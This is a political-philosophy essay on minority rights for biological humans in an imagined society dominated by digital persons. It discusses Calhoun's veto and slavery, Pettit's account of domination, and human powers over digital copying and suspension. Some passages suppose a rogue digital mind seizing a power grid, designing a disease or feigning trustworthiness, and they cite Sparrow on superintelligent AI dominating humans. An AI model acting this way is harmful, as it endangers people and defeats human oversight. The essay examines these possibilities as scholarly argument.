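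Outsiders who can vote for a reserved office can decide who holds it, even if nobody makes a false declaration. Voters in the Federation may choose either the Bosniak or the Croat member of the presidency, and Bosniaks outnumber Croats there by about three to one. If turnout were equal and every Croat supported one candidate, roughly a third of the Bosniaks could still elect a different Croat. Croat parties complain that Željko Komšić, for whom Kovačević worked as an adviser, won the Croat seat this way. In the world of the fusion vote, just over 1% of digital persons could choose the human president in the same way. Human seats would therefore need a separate roll of human voters, and anyone wrongly left off it would lose a vote as well as the chance to stand.

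### Rights attached to needs

Opening reserved farmland to anyone living in an organic body would avoid the need to define humans, and other protections could work the same way. People can use a wheelchair ramp without joining a group, and someone who breaks a leg can use it until the leg heals. A right to breathable air, safe food and a survivable temperature could belong to everyone who depends on an organic body.

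The man with the artificial brain would qualify because the rest of him would die without air. The schoolteacher would also qualify, without having to declare anything. The uploaded woman and the digital daughter would not need this right, but under Fineman's approach they could claim electricity and working hardware.

Mass declaration threatens such a right much less. If a trillion digital persons declared that they needed air, a clean atmosphere would cost no more than before. Cash payments are more vulnerable. If just 1% of digital persons falsely claimed a living allowance meant for people who eat, the number of recipients would double. The state could discourage this by providing meals and cool housing instead of money, because most digital persons would have no use for either. Some would resell the meals, but that is a much smaller problem than losing control of a legislature.

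Backups would cause a harder dispute. An official might argue that a woman with a recent brain scan on file no longer depends on her body, since a computer could run the scan if she died. She could reasonably answer that the copy might not be her. The law should not make her settle that question to stay alive, so it should treat her as dependent on her body for as long as she lives in it and no other body or machine is running her mind.

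Rights attached to needs would not preserve human culture, which would still depend on open associations like those that South Africa's constitution protects.

### Seats and vetoes without a protected people

A need for air, like vulnerability in general, is a much weaker reason for reserved seats than for material help. Reserved seats would also bring back the incentive to cheat. A digital person gains nothing from a false claim to oxygen, but if people with organic bodies elected a fifth of the legislature, joining their roll could make a vote worth 25 times as much. Because everybody can use political power, the law could not rely on digital persons to stay off that roll.

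There is still some case for giving biological humans a voice. Digital legislators could overlook a danger that people who breathe would notice at once. A few delegates with the right to see bills early, question ministers and force a public hearing could correct this without having a vote on the budget.

Much of the protection a human veto would provide does not require a protected group, because any person who depended on an organic body could ask a court to stop a measure that would make the air unbreathable. In *Sejdić and Finci*, the European Court of Human Rights confirmed that people may challenge a law before it is applied to them if they belong to a class that it risks affecting directly. Someone whom the fusion plants would kill should easily meet this test.

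The people who depend on the right would still need a separate vote on any repeal, since the digital majority could otherwise abolish it. The Venice Commission's advice on a 2006 reform plan offers some support for such a narrow group veto. The Commission thought Bosnia might be able to exclude the Others from a House of Peoples that no longer made ordinary laws and dealt mainly with the vital interest veto, because only the constituent peoples held that veto. Kovačević also included a chamber confined to protecting language, culture, religion and tradition among the reforms he found acceptable.

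A digital person could object that a limit on heat affects everyone who wants cheap electricity. This is true, and digital persons would still vote on any repeal. The second vote would only stop them from removing a protection that other people need to survive.

That second vote would require a register of people who depend on organic bodies, and digital persons might borrow bodies shortly before the vote to swing the result. To prevent this, the law could register only people who had depended on an organic body continuously for ten years, with no other copy running elsewhere. A digital person who met that requirement would have as much to lose from the repeal as any human, so there would be no good reason to refuse them a vote.

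## Calhoun's minority veto and the protection of slavery

If repealing the right to breathable air required a separate human vote, humans would hold a minority veto. One of the fullest early arguments for such vetoes came from John C. Calhoun (1782–1850), a South Carolina planter and defender of slavery who served as vice-president, secretary of state and senator. In 1837 he told the Senate that slavery was "a positive good". He made his argument for minority vetoes in *A Disquisition on Government*, written near the end of his life and reprinted in *Union and Liberty* (1992). The *Disquisition* says very little about slavery, and its argument would suit almost any outnumbered group, including humans among digital persons.

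### The argument of the Disquisition

Calhoun started from the claim that people feel what happens to themselves more strongly than what happens to others, so they will sacrifice other people's interests when these conflict with their own. He thought government exists to restrain them, but that officials have the same tendency and will use its powers to enrich themselves unless something prevents it.

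Elections help because voters can remove officials who ignore them. Calhoun considered the vote indispensable but thought it only moved power from the officials to whoever elected them. This would be harmless if all citizens had the same interests, because a law that ruined one would ruin them all.

Calhoun's main example of how interests diverge was taxation. Suppose a government taxes 100 people $100 each and spends the $10,000 on wages for 60 of them to build a harbour. Each of the 60 comes out about $67 ahead, and each of the other 40 is $100 poorer. The 60 then have a reason to vote for a second harbour. He was thinking of the tariff of 1828, which many Southerners believed made them pay higher prices to support northern factories.

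Calhoun did not think a written constitution could protect the minority from the majority. He argued that the majority does not need limits on power, because it can protect itself by voting. The minority will read those limits strictly and the majority will read them loosely, and the majority's reading will prevail because it controls the officials who apply them. Dividing the government into branches does not help if the same majority controls every branch.

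Calhoun's solution was to count interests as well as people. He called more than half of all voters a "numerical majority" and distinguished it from a "concurrent majority", which exists when a majority within each major interest agrees to a measure. Each interest therefore needs a share in making the laws or a veto on carrying them out. In practice, he wanted any state to be able to nullify a federal law within its borders. In a companion work he proposed two presidents, one for each section of the country, who would both have to approve every act of Congress.

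The obvious objection to a minority veto is that it would cause deadlock. Calhoun replied that people compromise when they have to, and pointed to juries, which usually reach a verdict even though all 12 members must agree. His most extreme example was the Polish parliament, where a single member could defeat a bill and cancel everything else passed in that session. He admitted that foreign powers had exploited the system to control the election of Poland's kings. They also bribed members to use the veto, and by 1795 Poland's neighbours had divided the whole country among themselves.

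The comparison with juries has a different weakness. Jurors have no stake in the verdict and want to go home, but a group that likes the existing law loses nothing by refusing to change it. The government can still function when one bill is blocked, so the pressure to compromise may fall entirely on the side that wants reform.

James Madison, who had helped write the US Constitution, attacked nullification. Under Calhoun's plan, the other states could overrule a nullifying state only by amending the Constitution, which required the approval of three-quarters of the states. Madison calculated in 1830 that seven of the 24 states could therefore impose their reading of the Constitution on the other 17.

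### The protections slaveholders already had

Slaveholders never got the formal veto that Calhoun wanted, but other rules gave them a good deal of power. One, the three-fifths clause, based each state's seats in the House of Representatives on its free population plus three-fifths of the people it enslaved. Enslaved people could not vote, so counting them only added to the power of those who could. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *The Impact of the Three-fifths Clause on Representation* (2021) explains that southern states had wanted to count all enslaved people and northern states none.

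From 1793 each state received one representative for every 33,000 people, counted in this way. An area with 33,000 free people and no slavery earned one representative. So did an area with 15,000 free people and 30,000 enslaved people, because three-fifths of 30,000 is 18,000. If a state had *e* enslaved people for every free person, a free person there had this much representation compared with a free person in a state without slavery:

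weight = 1 + 0.6*e*

In the second area, *e* is 2 and the weight is 2.2. The three-fifths clause gave masters more weight as they enslaved more people, and a reserved seat for humans would give each human vote more weight as humans became more outnumbered.

According to BlackPast, an online encyclopedia of Black history, slaveholding states had 47 seats in the House in 1793 and would have had 33 without the three-fifths clause. By the figures of the Center for the Study of the American Constitution, counting enslaved people in full would have given those states six more. Teaching American History, an educational site, therefore describes the clause as to some extent a limit on slaveholders' power. That is a fair description of the bargain between the delegates, but every seat gained from counting enslaved people went to a state whose voters had an interest in keeping them enslaved.

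The three-fifths clause also affected presidential elections, because a state's electoral votes depended on its seats in Congress. Thomas Jefferson beat John Adams by 73 electoral votes to 65 in 1800. Rosin (2018), in *The Three-Fifths Rule and the Presidential Elections of 1800 and 1824*, accepts the usual count that 13 of Jefferson's votes and two of Adams's came from the clause. Without those votes, Adams would have won 63 to 60. But Rosin doubts that the clause decided the election, because without it Congress would probably have chosen a different number of people per representative. Depending on that number, his projections range from a certain Adams victory to a 71–70 win for Jefferson. He thinks the case is stronger that John Quincy Adams, a fierce opponent of slavery, owed his election in 1824–25 to the clause.

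Every state has two Senate seats regardless of population. Politicians kept the number of free and slave states roughly equal for three decades, often by admitting one of each.

| End of year | Free states | Slave states |
|---|---|---|
| 1819 | 11 | 11 |
| 1821 | 12 | 12 |
| 1837 | 13 | 13 |
| 1845 | 13 | 15 |
| 1848 | 15 | 15 |
| 1850 | 16 | 15 |

By 1850 the free states had more than 13 million inhabitants, while the slave states had about 6.4 million free inhabitants. A free person in a slave state therefore had roughly twice as much representation in the Senate as a person in a free state. The House voted in 1846 and 1847 to ban slavery from any territory taken from Mexico, but the ban failed in the Senate both times.

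This informal veto lasted only as long as the balance did, so defending slavery where it existed came to require its expansion into new states. As secretary of state, Calhoun supported annexing Texas to offset the growth of the North. In his last major speech, which a colleague read because he was too ill, he opposed admitting California as a free state. He died in March 1850, and California's admission that September ended the balance.

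A third protection kept slavery off the House agenda. Abolitionists in the 1830s sent Congress as many as 130,000 petitions in one year. In May 1836 the House voted 117 to 68 to adopt what became known as the gag rule. According to DocsTeach, a teaching site run by the US National Archives, the House then set aside every petition about slavery without reading it on the floor, printing it or sending it to a committee. From 1840 the House refused to accept such petitions at all.

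Slave states had only about 100 of the 240 House seats, so they could not have passed the gag rule alone. Northern Democrats supported it because they thought the petitions endangered the Union and wasted time, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. John Quincy Adams, who had entered the House after his presidency, argued that everyone, enslaved or free, had a right to petition. In 1842 his opponents tried to censure him for antislavery agitation, but the House set the motion aside by 106 votes to 93. The House repealed the gag rule in 1844 by 108 votes to 80.

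Abolitionists would have lost any vote to end slavery in those years. The gag rule also denied them a hearing, the only thing such a small minority could still expect.

### Why the argument fails for slavery

Calhoun's rule would give a veto to every group that the government might treat unequally and harmfully. No group in the United States fitted that description better than the 3.2 million people enslaved in 1850, who had neither a veto nor a vote. Enslaved people made up about 58% of the population of his state, South Carolina. His version of the veto could stop officials from carrying out laws as well as legislators from passing them, so with it enslaved people could have disbanded the slave patrols.

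Calhoun avoided this conclusion with two assumptions. He claimed that everyone within an interest wants the same things from the government, so its rich and educated members protect the others. This might be roughly true of cotton planters and their shipping agents, but it is absurd for a planter and the people he owned. He also wrote that liberty is "a reward to be earned", and he thought that people he considered ignorant or degraded had not earned it. The introduction to Constitution Society's *John C. Calhoun* concludes that his theory includes no natural rights and bases liberty on the subjection of others. Humans should be wary of borrowing from this theory, because a digital majority that thought much faster might decide that humans had not earned liberty either.

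Calhoun's view of human nature also implied that South Carolina's slaveholders, a ruling minority, would abuse their power. He insisted that a ruling minority would do so as readily as a ruling majority, because both consist of people who care most about themselves.

Another problem is that when the law already puts one person in another's power, vetoing changes to the law keeps that person there, even though a veto looks defensive because its holder only blocks changes. Giving other groups vetoes would not fix this. The planters' power in Congress helped to preserve laws that let a planter sell another person's child, which went far beyond keeping intruders out of his own home. White South Africans could have used a general veto after apartheid in a similar way.

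Much of Calhoun's diagnosis holds apart from his defense of slavery. A group that always loses gets little protection from its votes, and written limits on the majority are unreliable when the majority interprets them. Such a group may therefore need the power to block some decisions. Calhoun's mistake was to let a group's veto protect any interest it had, including an interest in ruling others.

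### Domination in both directions

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom helps to set the missing limit. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes him as saying that one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other could make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the more powerful party to take account of what the others consider their interests. Pettit later wrote of "uncontrolled" interference. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) explains this with Pettit's image of a bridled horse. The rider may let the horse wander wherever it likes, but the horse is not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

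Having power over someone does not always mean dominating them. A tax inspector can take a shopkeeper's money, but only under rules that the shopkeeper can challenge in court, criticise in public and help to change by voting. Pettit therefore strongly emphasises people's ability to contest decisions. He also proposes an "eyeball test", which free citizens pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery.

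Suppose the digital majority likes humans. It pays to cool their cities and keeps the fusion plants in orbit, but it could repeal the clean-air law at any time. A human mayor who wanted to criticise the digital president would have to consider whether it was worth risking her city's air. Humans would fail the eyeball test even though nobody had harmed them. The problem is that they need such laws to stay alive and cannot prevent their repeal. Losing a vote is not domination by itself, and a human who loses one on copyright has no more to complain about than a digital person on the same side.

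Suppose an early law requires digital persons to get a human owner's permission before they change jobs, move to another server or edit their own memories. They later gain the right to vote, and 99% of them support a bill to abolish the requirement. The human representatives veto it. The veto adds no new restriction, but a trillion digital persons still need permission to change jobs.

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, applies the same reasoning to superintelligent AI. He starts from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 remark that if humans were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Many people who worry about such machines hope to make them friendly, but Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He argues that even an AI that asked humans what they wanted and then did it would dominate them if they could not stop it from doing something else. To avoid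 dominating them, it would have to be unable to act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence. He concludes that people who take the prospect of superintelligence seriously have strong reason to halt research that might lead to it.

Luck replies that God, as many philosophers imagine Him, could also interfere in anyone's life, and nobody could overthrow Him. If Sparrow is right, people who value freedom should hope that God does not exist, so anyone who would welcome God's existence must reject part of the argument. The comparison shows that a person might accept being dominated in return for something good enough. It is much less reassuring about a digital electorate, because voters, unlike a God who is perfectly good by nature, can change their minds at the next election.

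Sparrow's standard may also be too strict for a society with laws. He writes that the ultimate check on a government is the citizens' capacity to overthrow it. No group of 1% has that capacity alone, so by this standard no constitution could make humans free in the world of the fusion vote. Pettit's definition, however, allows for degrees. Jews make up about 0.5% of Britain's population and could not overthrow its government, but they have courts, equal citizenship and allies, so they are far less dominated than the Jews of medieval England, whom Edward I expelled by decree in 1290. Sparrow was also writing about a single superior intelligence, whereas a trillion digital persons would presumably have rival parties and independent judges who could restrain one another.

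### A test for special rights

Calhoun's mistake and Pettit's account of domination suggest three questions to ask about any asymmetric right:

1. Does the right protect its holders' own basic interests, or does it control someone else's?
2. Would a weaker measure protect those interests well enough?
3. Can the people it burdens contest it before an impartial body?

Basic interests here include life, health, food, physical safety and enough control over one's own affairs to live as one chooses. Many rights both protect their holders and restrict others, so the answer to the opening question is often a matter of degree. A right that mainly controls other people cannot be justified as a minority right. If a right does some of each, its holders should have to show that nothing weaker would work and that the people it burdens can get a fair hearing.

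The question about weaker measures applies Dworkin's rule against needlessly burdensome policies. The need for a hearing follows from Pettit's emphasis on contestation, and the gag rule shows what can happen without one.

Constitutional protection for slavery fails the test, as it should. Planters had a basic interest in not being murdered, and many were afraid of a revolt like the one that ended slavery in Haiti. Ordinary criminal law could have protected their lives without letting them own anyone. Enslaved people also could not contest the arrangement, because southern courts did not let them testify against white people and the House of Representatives would not hear petitions about slavery.

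### A veto on changes to the atmosphere

A human veto over measures that would warm the Earth by more than half a degree, or make the air harmful to breathe, would protect lungs and crops. It would restrict how digital persons used energy, but not their minds, jobs or votes.

The limit on warming still allows a large increase in energy use. By common estimates, each extra watt of heat per square metre eventually warms the Earth's surface by about 0.8 degrees, at least for small changes. Half a degree of warming therefore allows about 0.6 extra watts per square metre. That is roughly 300 terawatts over the whole planet, or about 15 times the world's present energy use. Digital persons who wanted more energy could generate it in orbit.

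A neutral right to breathable air would be a weaker measure, but the digital majority could repeal it. Letting biological humans veto only the repeal of that right and measures that crossed the threshold seems close to the least protection that would work.

Humans could still abuse the atmospheric veto. Suppose a one-year construction project would warm the Earth by 0.6 degrees before it cooled again, and the human representatives refused consent unless digital persons paid them $1 trillion. The Turkish Cypriot legislators who blocked income tax used their veto for similar leverage. Digital persons should be able to ask a mixed court whether the project would endanger anyone who breathes. The court should be able to overrule a refusal unrelated to safety, and with that check the veto passes the test.

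### A fixed share of resources

A constitution might instead guarantee humans a fixed share of society's output. Part of the share would protect their basic interests in food, housing and cooling. The rest would be wealth that digital persons might need more.

The right percentage is hard to set in advance. Suppose 10 billion humans each need $10,000 a year and the economy produces $10 quadrillion, somewhat less than 100 times current world output. A 10% share would give each human $100,000. If the economy then grew tenfold, each would get $1 million, although their needs had hardly changed. The 0.01% share in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise would give each human only $100 in the smaller economy, and would not reach $10,000 until that economy had grown 100 times larger.

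The best defence of a fixed share is that it is difficult to erode. A digital legislature could let inflation reduce the value of a cash allowance, or interpret "need" a little more narrowly every year. Digital persons could also bid up the price of land and electricity until the allowance no longer covered a flat with air conditioning. A percentage would grow along with their buying power, and officials could calculate it without asking humans to prove that they were poor. Humans would then not have to beg the majority for money each year, which matters for the eyeball test.

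But a guaranteed basket of goods would have most of these advantages. If the law promised each human a certain amount of food, living space and cooling, the guarantee would keep its value whatever happened to prices. Humans could also own some of the farms and cooling plants. The case for making a fixed share a right therefore fails, except perhaps for a small reserve that pays out only when the basket falls short. Humans might still get a larger share by bargaining.

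### Human-only high office

Reserving the presidency for humans would exclude 99% of citizens in the world of the fusion vote, a much larger share than Fiji's reserved premiership did. A human president would have power over digital persons' taxes, police and hardware, so the rule would mainly give humans control over other people's interests.

Its defenders would probably appeal to security. The president may command weapons that can kill every human, and a digital president running a thousand times faster than a human mind could start and finish a war before a human minister woke up. A hacker might also alter the president's loyalties without anyone noticing. The United States already allows only natural-born citizens to become president, partly because its founders feared foreign influence.

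These dangers are real, but they come from particular powers of the office, not the office as a whole. The law could require both a human official and a digital official to authorise any use of force likely to kill large numbers of either group. It could also impose a waiting period in calendar time and have independent engineers check a digital president for tampering. Human presidents would need checks too, since people can bribe or blackmail them. Calhoun's proposal for two presidents went much too far, because each could have vetoed every law, including laws unrelated to security.

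A person excluded by a ban also has no individual finding to contest. A digital candidate could prove that she was honest, secure and popular with human voters and still be ineligible. Reserving high office for humans fails on all three questions.

### Human control of digital reproduction

If humans decided when digital persons could copy themselves, they would control one of the most personal choices another group could make. Slavery gave masters similar power. The law made the child of an enslaved mother a slave, so a planter grew richer with each birth and could sell the child. Humans who controlled copying would gain politically from keeping the number of digital voters low, but financially from allowing copies of obedient workers.

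The case for control is still strong because, as Bostrom and Shulman point out, voters could be mass-produced. The constitution would offer little protection to anyone if a party could manufacture enough voters to amend it.

However, most of the people who lost influence to such a party would be digital supporters of its rivals. They would want limits on copying too, so humans don't need to control those limits. An independent agency could issue copying permits under rules that applied to everyone. Its members would include digital persons, and its decisions could be appealed to the courts.

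Another neutral option is to make new voters wait, but its effect depends on the length of the wait. If digital persons doubled every year and could vote only at 18, just one in 262,144 would be old enough. Out of a trillion digital persons, fewer than four million could vote, so 10 billion humans would govern everyone else even though the voting age was the same for both groups. With a four-year wait, 62.5 billion digital persons could vote, about six times the number of humans. The wait would still give rival parties and the agency time to respond to a suspicious surge in copying.

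Human control of reproduction therefore fails the test, but a general limit on copying could pass. Its supporters would have to show that it was no stricter than was necessary for elections and welfare payments.

### A human power to suspend digital persons

A power to switch other people off is close to Pettit's central example of domination. A digital person whom humans could suspend at will would have reason to flatter them all her life, even if none of them ever suspended her.

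It also has the most serious defence of the five. A dangerous digital person might copy itself onto thousands of machines, take over a power grid or design a disease that harmed only organic bodies. If it could do this in minutes, humans could not wait for a trial. In the early years, perhaps nobody would know how to tell a trustworthy digital mind from one that was pretending, and a single mistake could be fatal to humans without harming digital persons.

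Slaveholders also defended slavery by citing the danger of ending it. In 1820 Jefferson compared slavery to holding a wolf by the ear, with "justice" on one side of the scale and "self-preservation" on the other. He was judging the danger of freeing people he himself owned. After emancipation, freed people did not carry out the massacres that many white Southerners had predicted, and they were the targets of much of the violence that followed. This does not show that digital persons would be safe, since they might have abilities that no freed person had. But it is a good reason not to let the people who control an off switch for digital persons be the only judges of whether they still need it.

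Alexander and Simon propose a weaker measure, reversible suspension with due process. An emergency officer, human or digital, could suspend someone for a few days on evidence of a grave threat, and a mixed court would then have to approve any extension. The same law could let the officer detain dangerous humans. It would also protect digital persons from dangerous neighbours, and no human would hold the power simply because they were human.

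If at first humans alone could be trusted with the switch, their control should end on a fixed date unless independent inspectors found it still necessary. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AIs may deserve compensation for restrictions imposed for public safety, and that the case for it is especially strong if society can pay once intense safety measures are no longer needed. Compensation would also make humans consider the cost before renewing their own powers.

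Suspended people have unusual difficulty contesting what has happened to them. Unlike a prisoner, who can write to a lawyer, someone who is switched off cannot read the accusation or even know that there is one. A representative could speak for them, but it would be better to run them on an isolated machine during the hearing. The machine should run at human speed, because three days alone would feel like more than eight years to a person running a thousand times faster.
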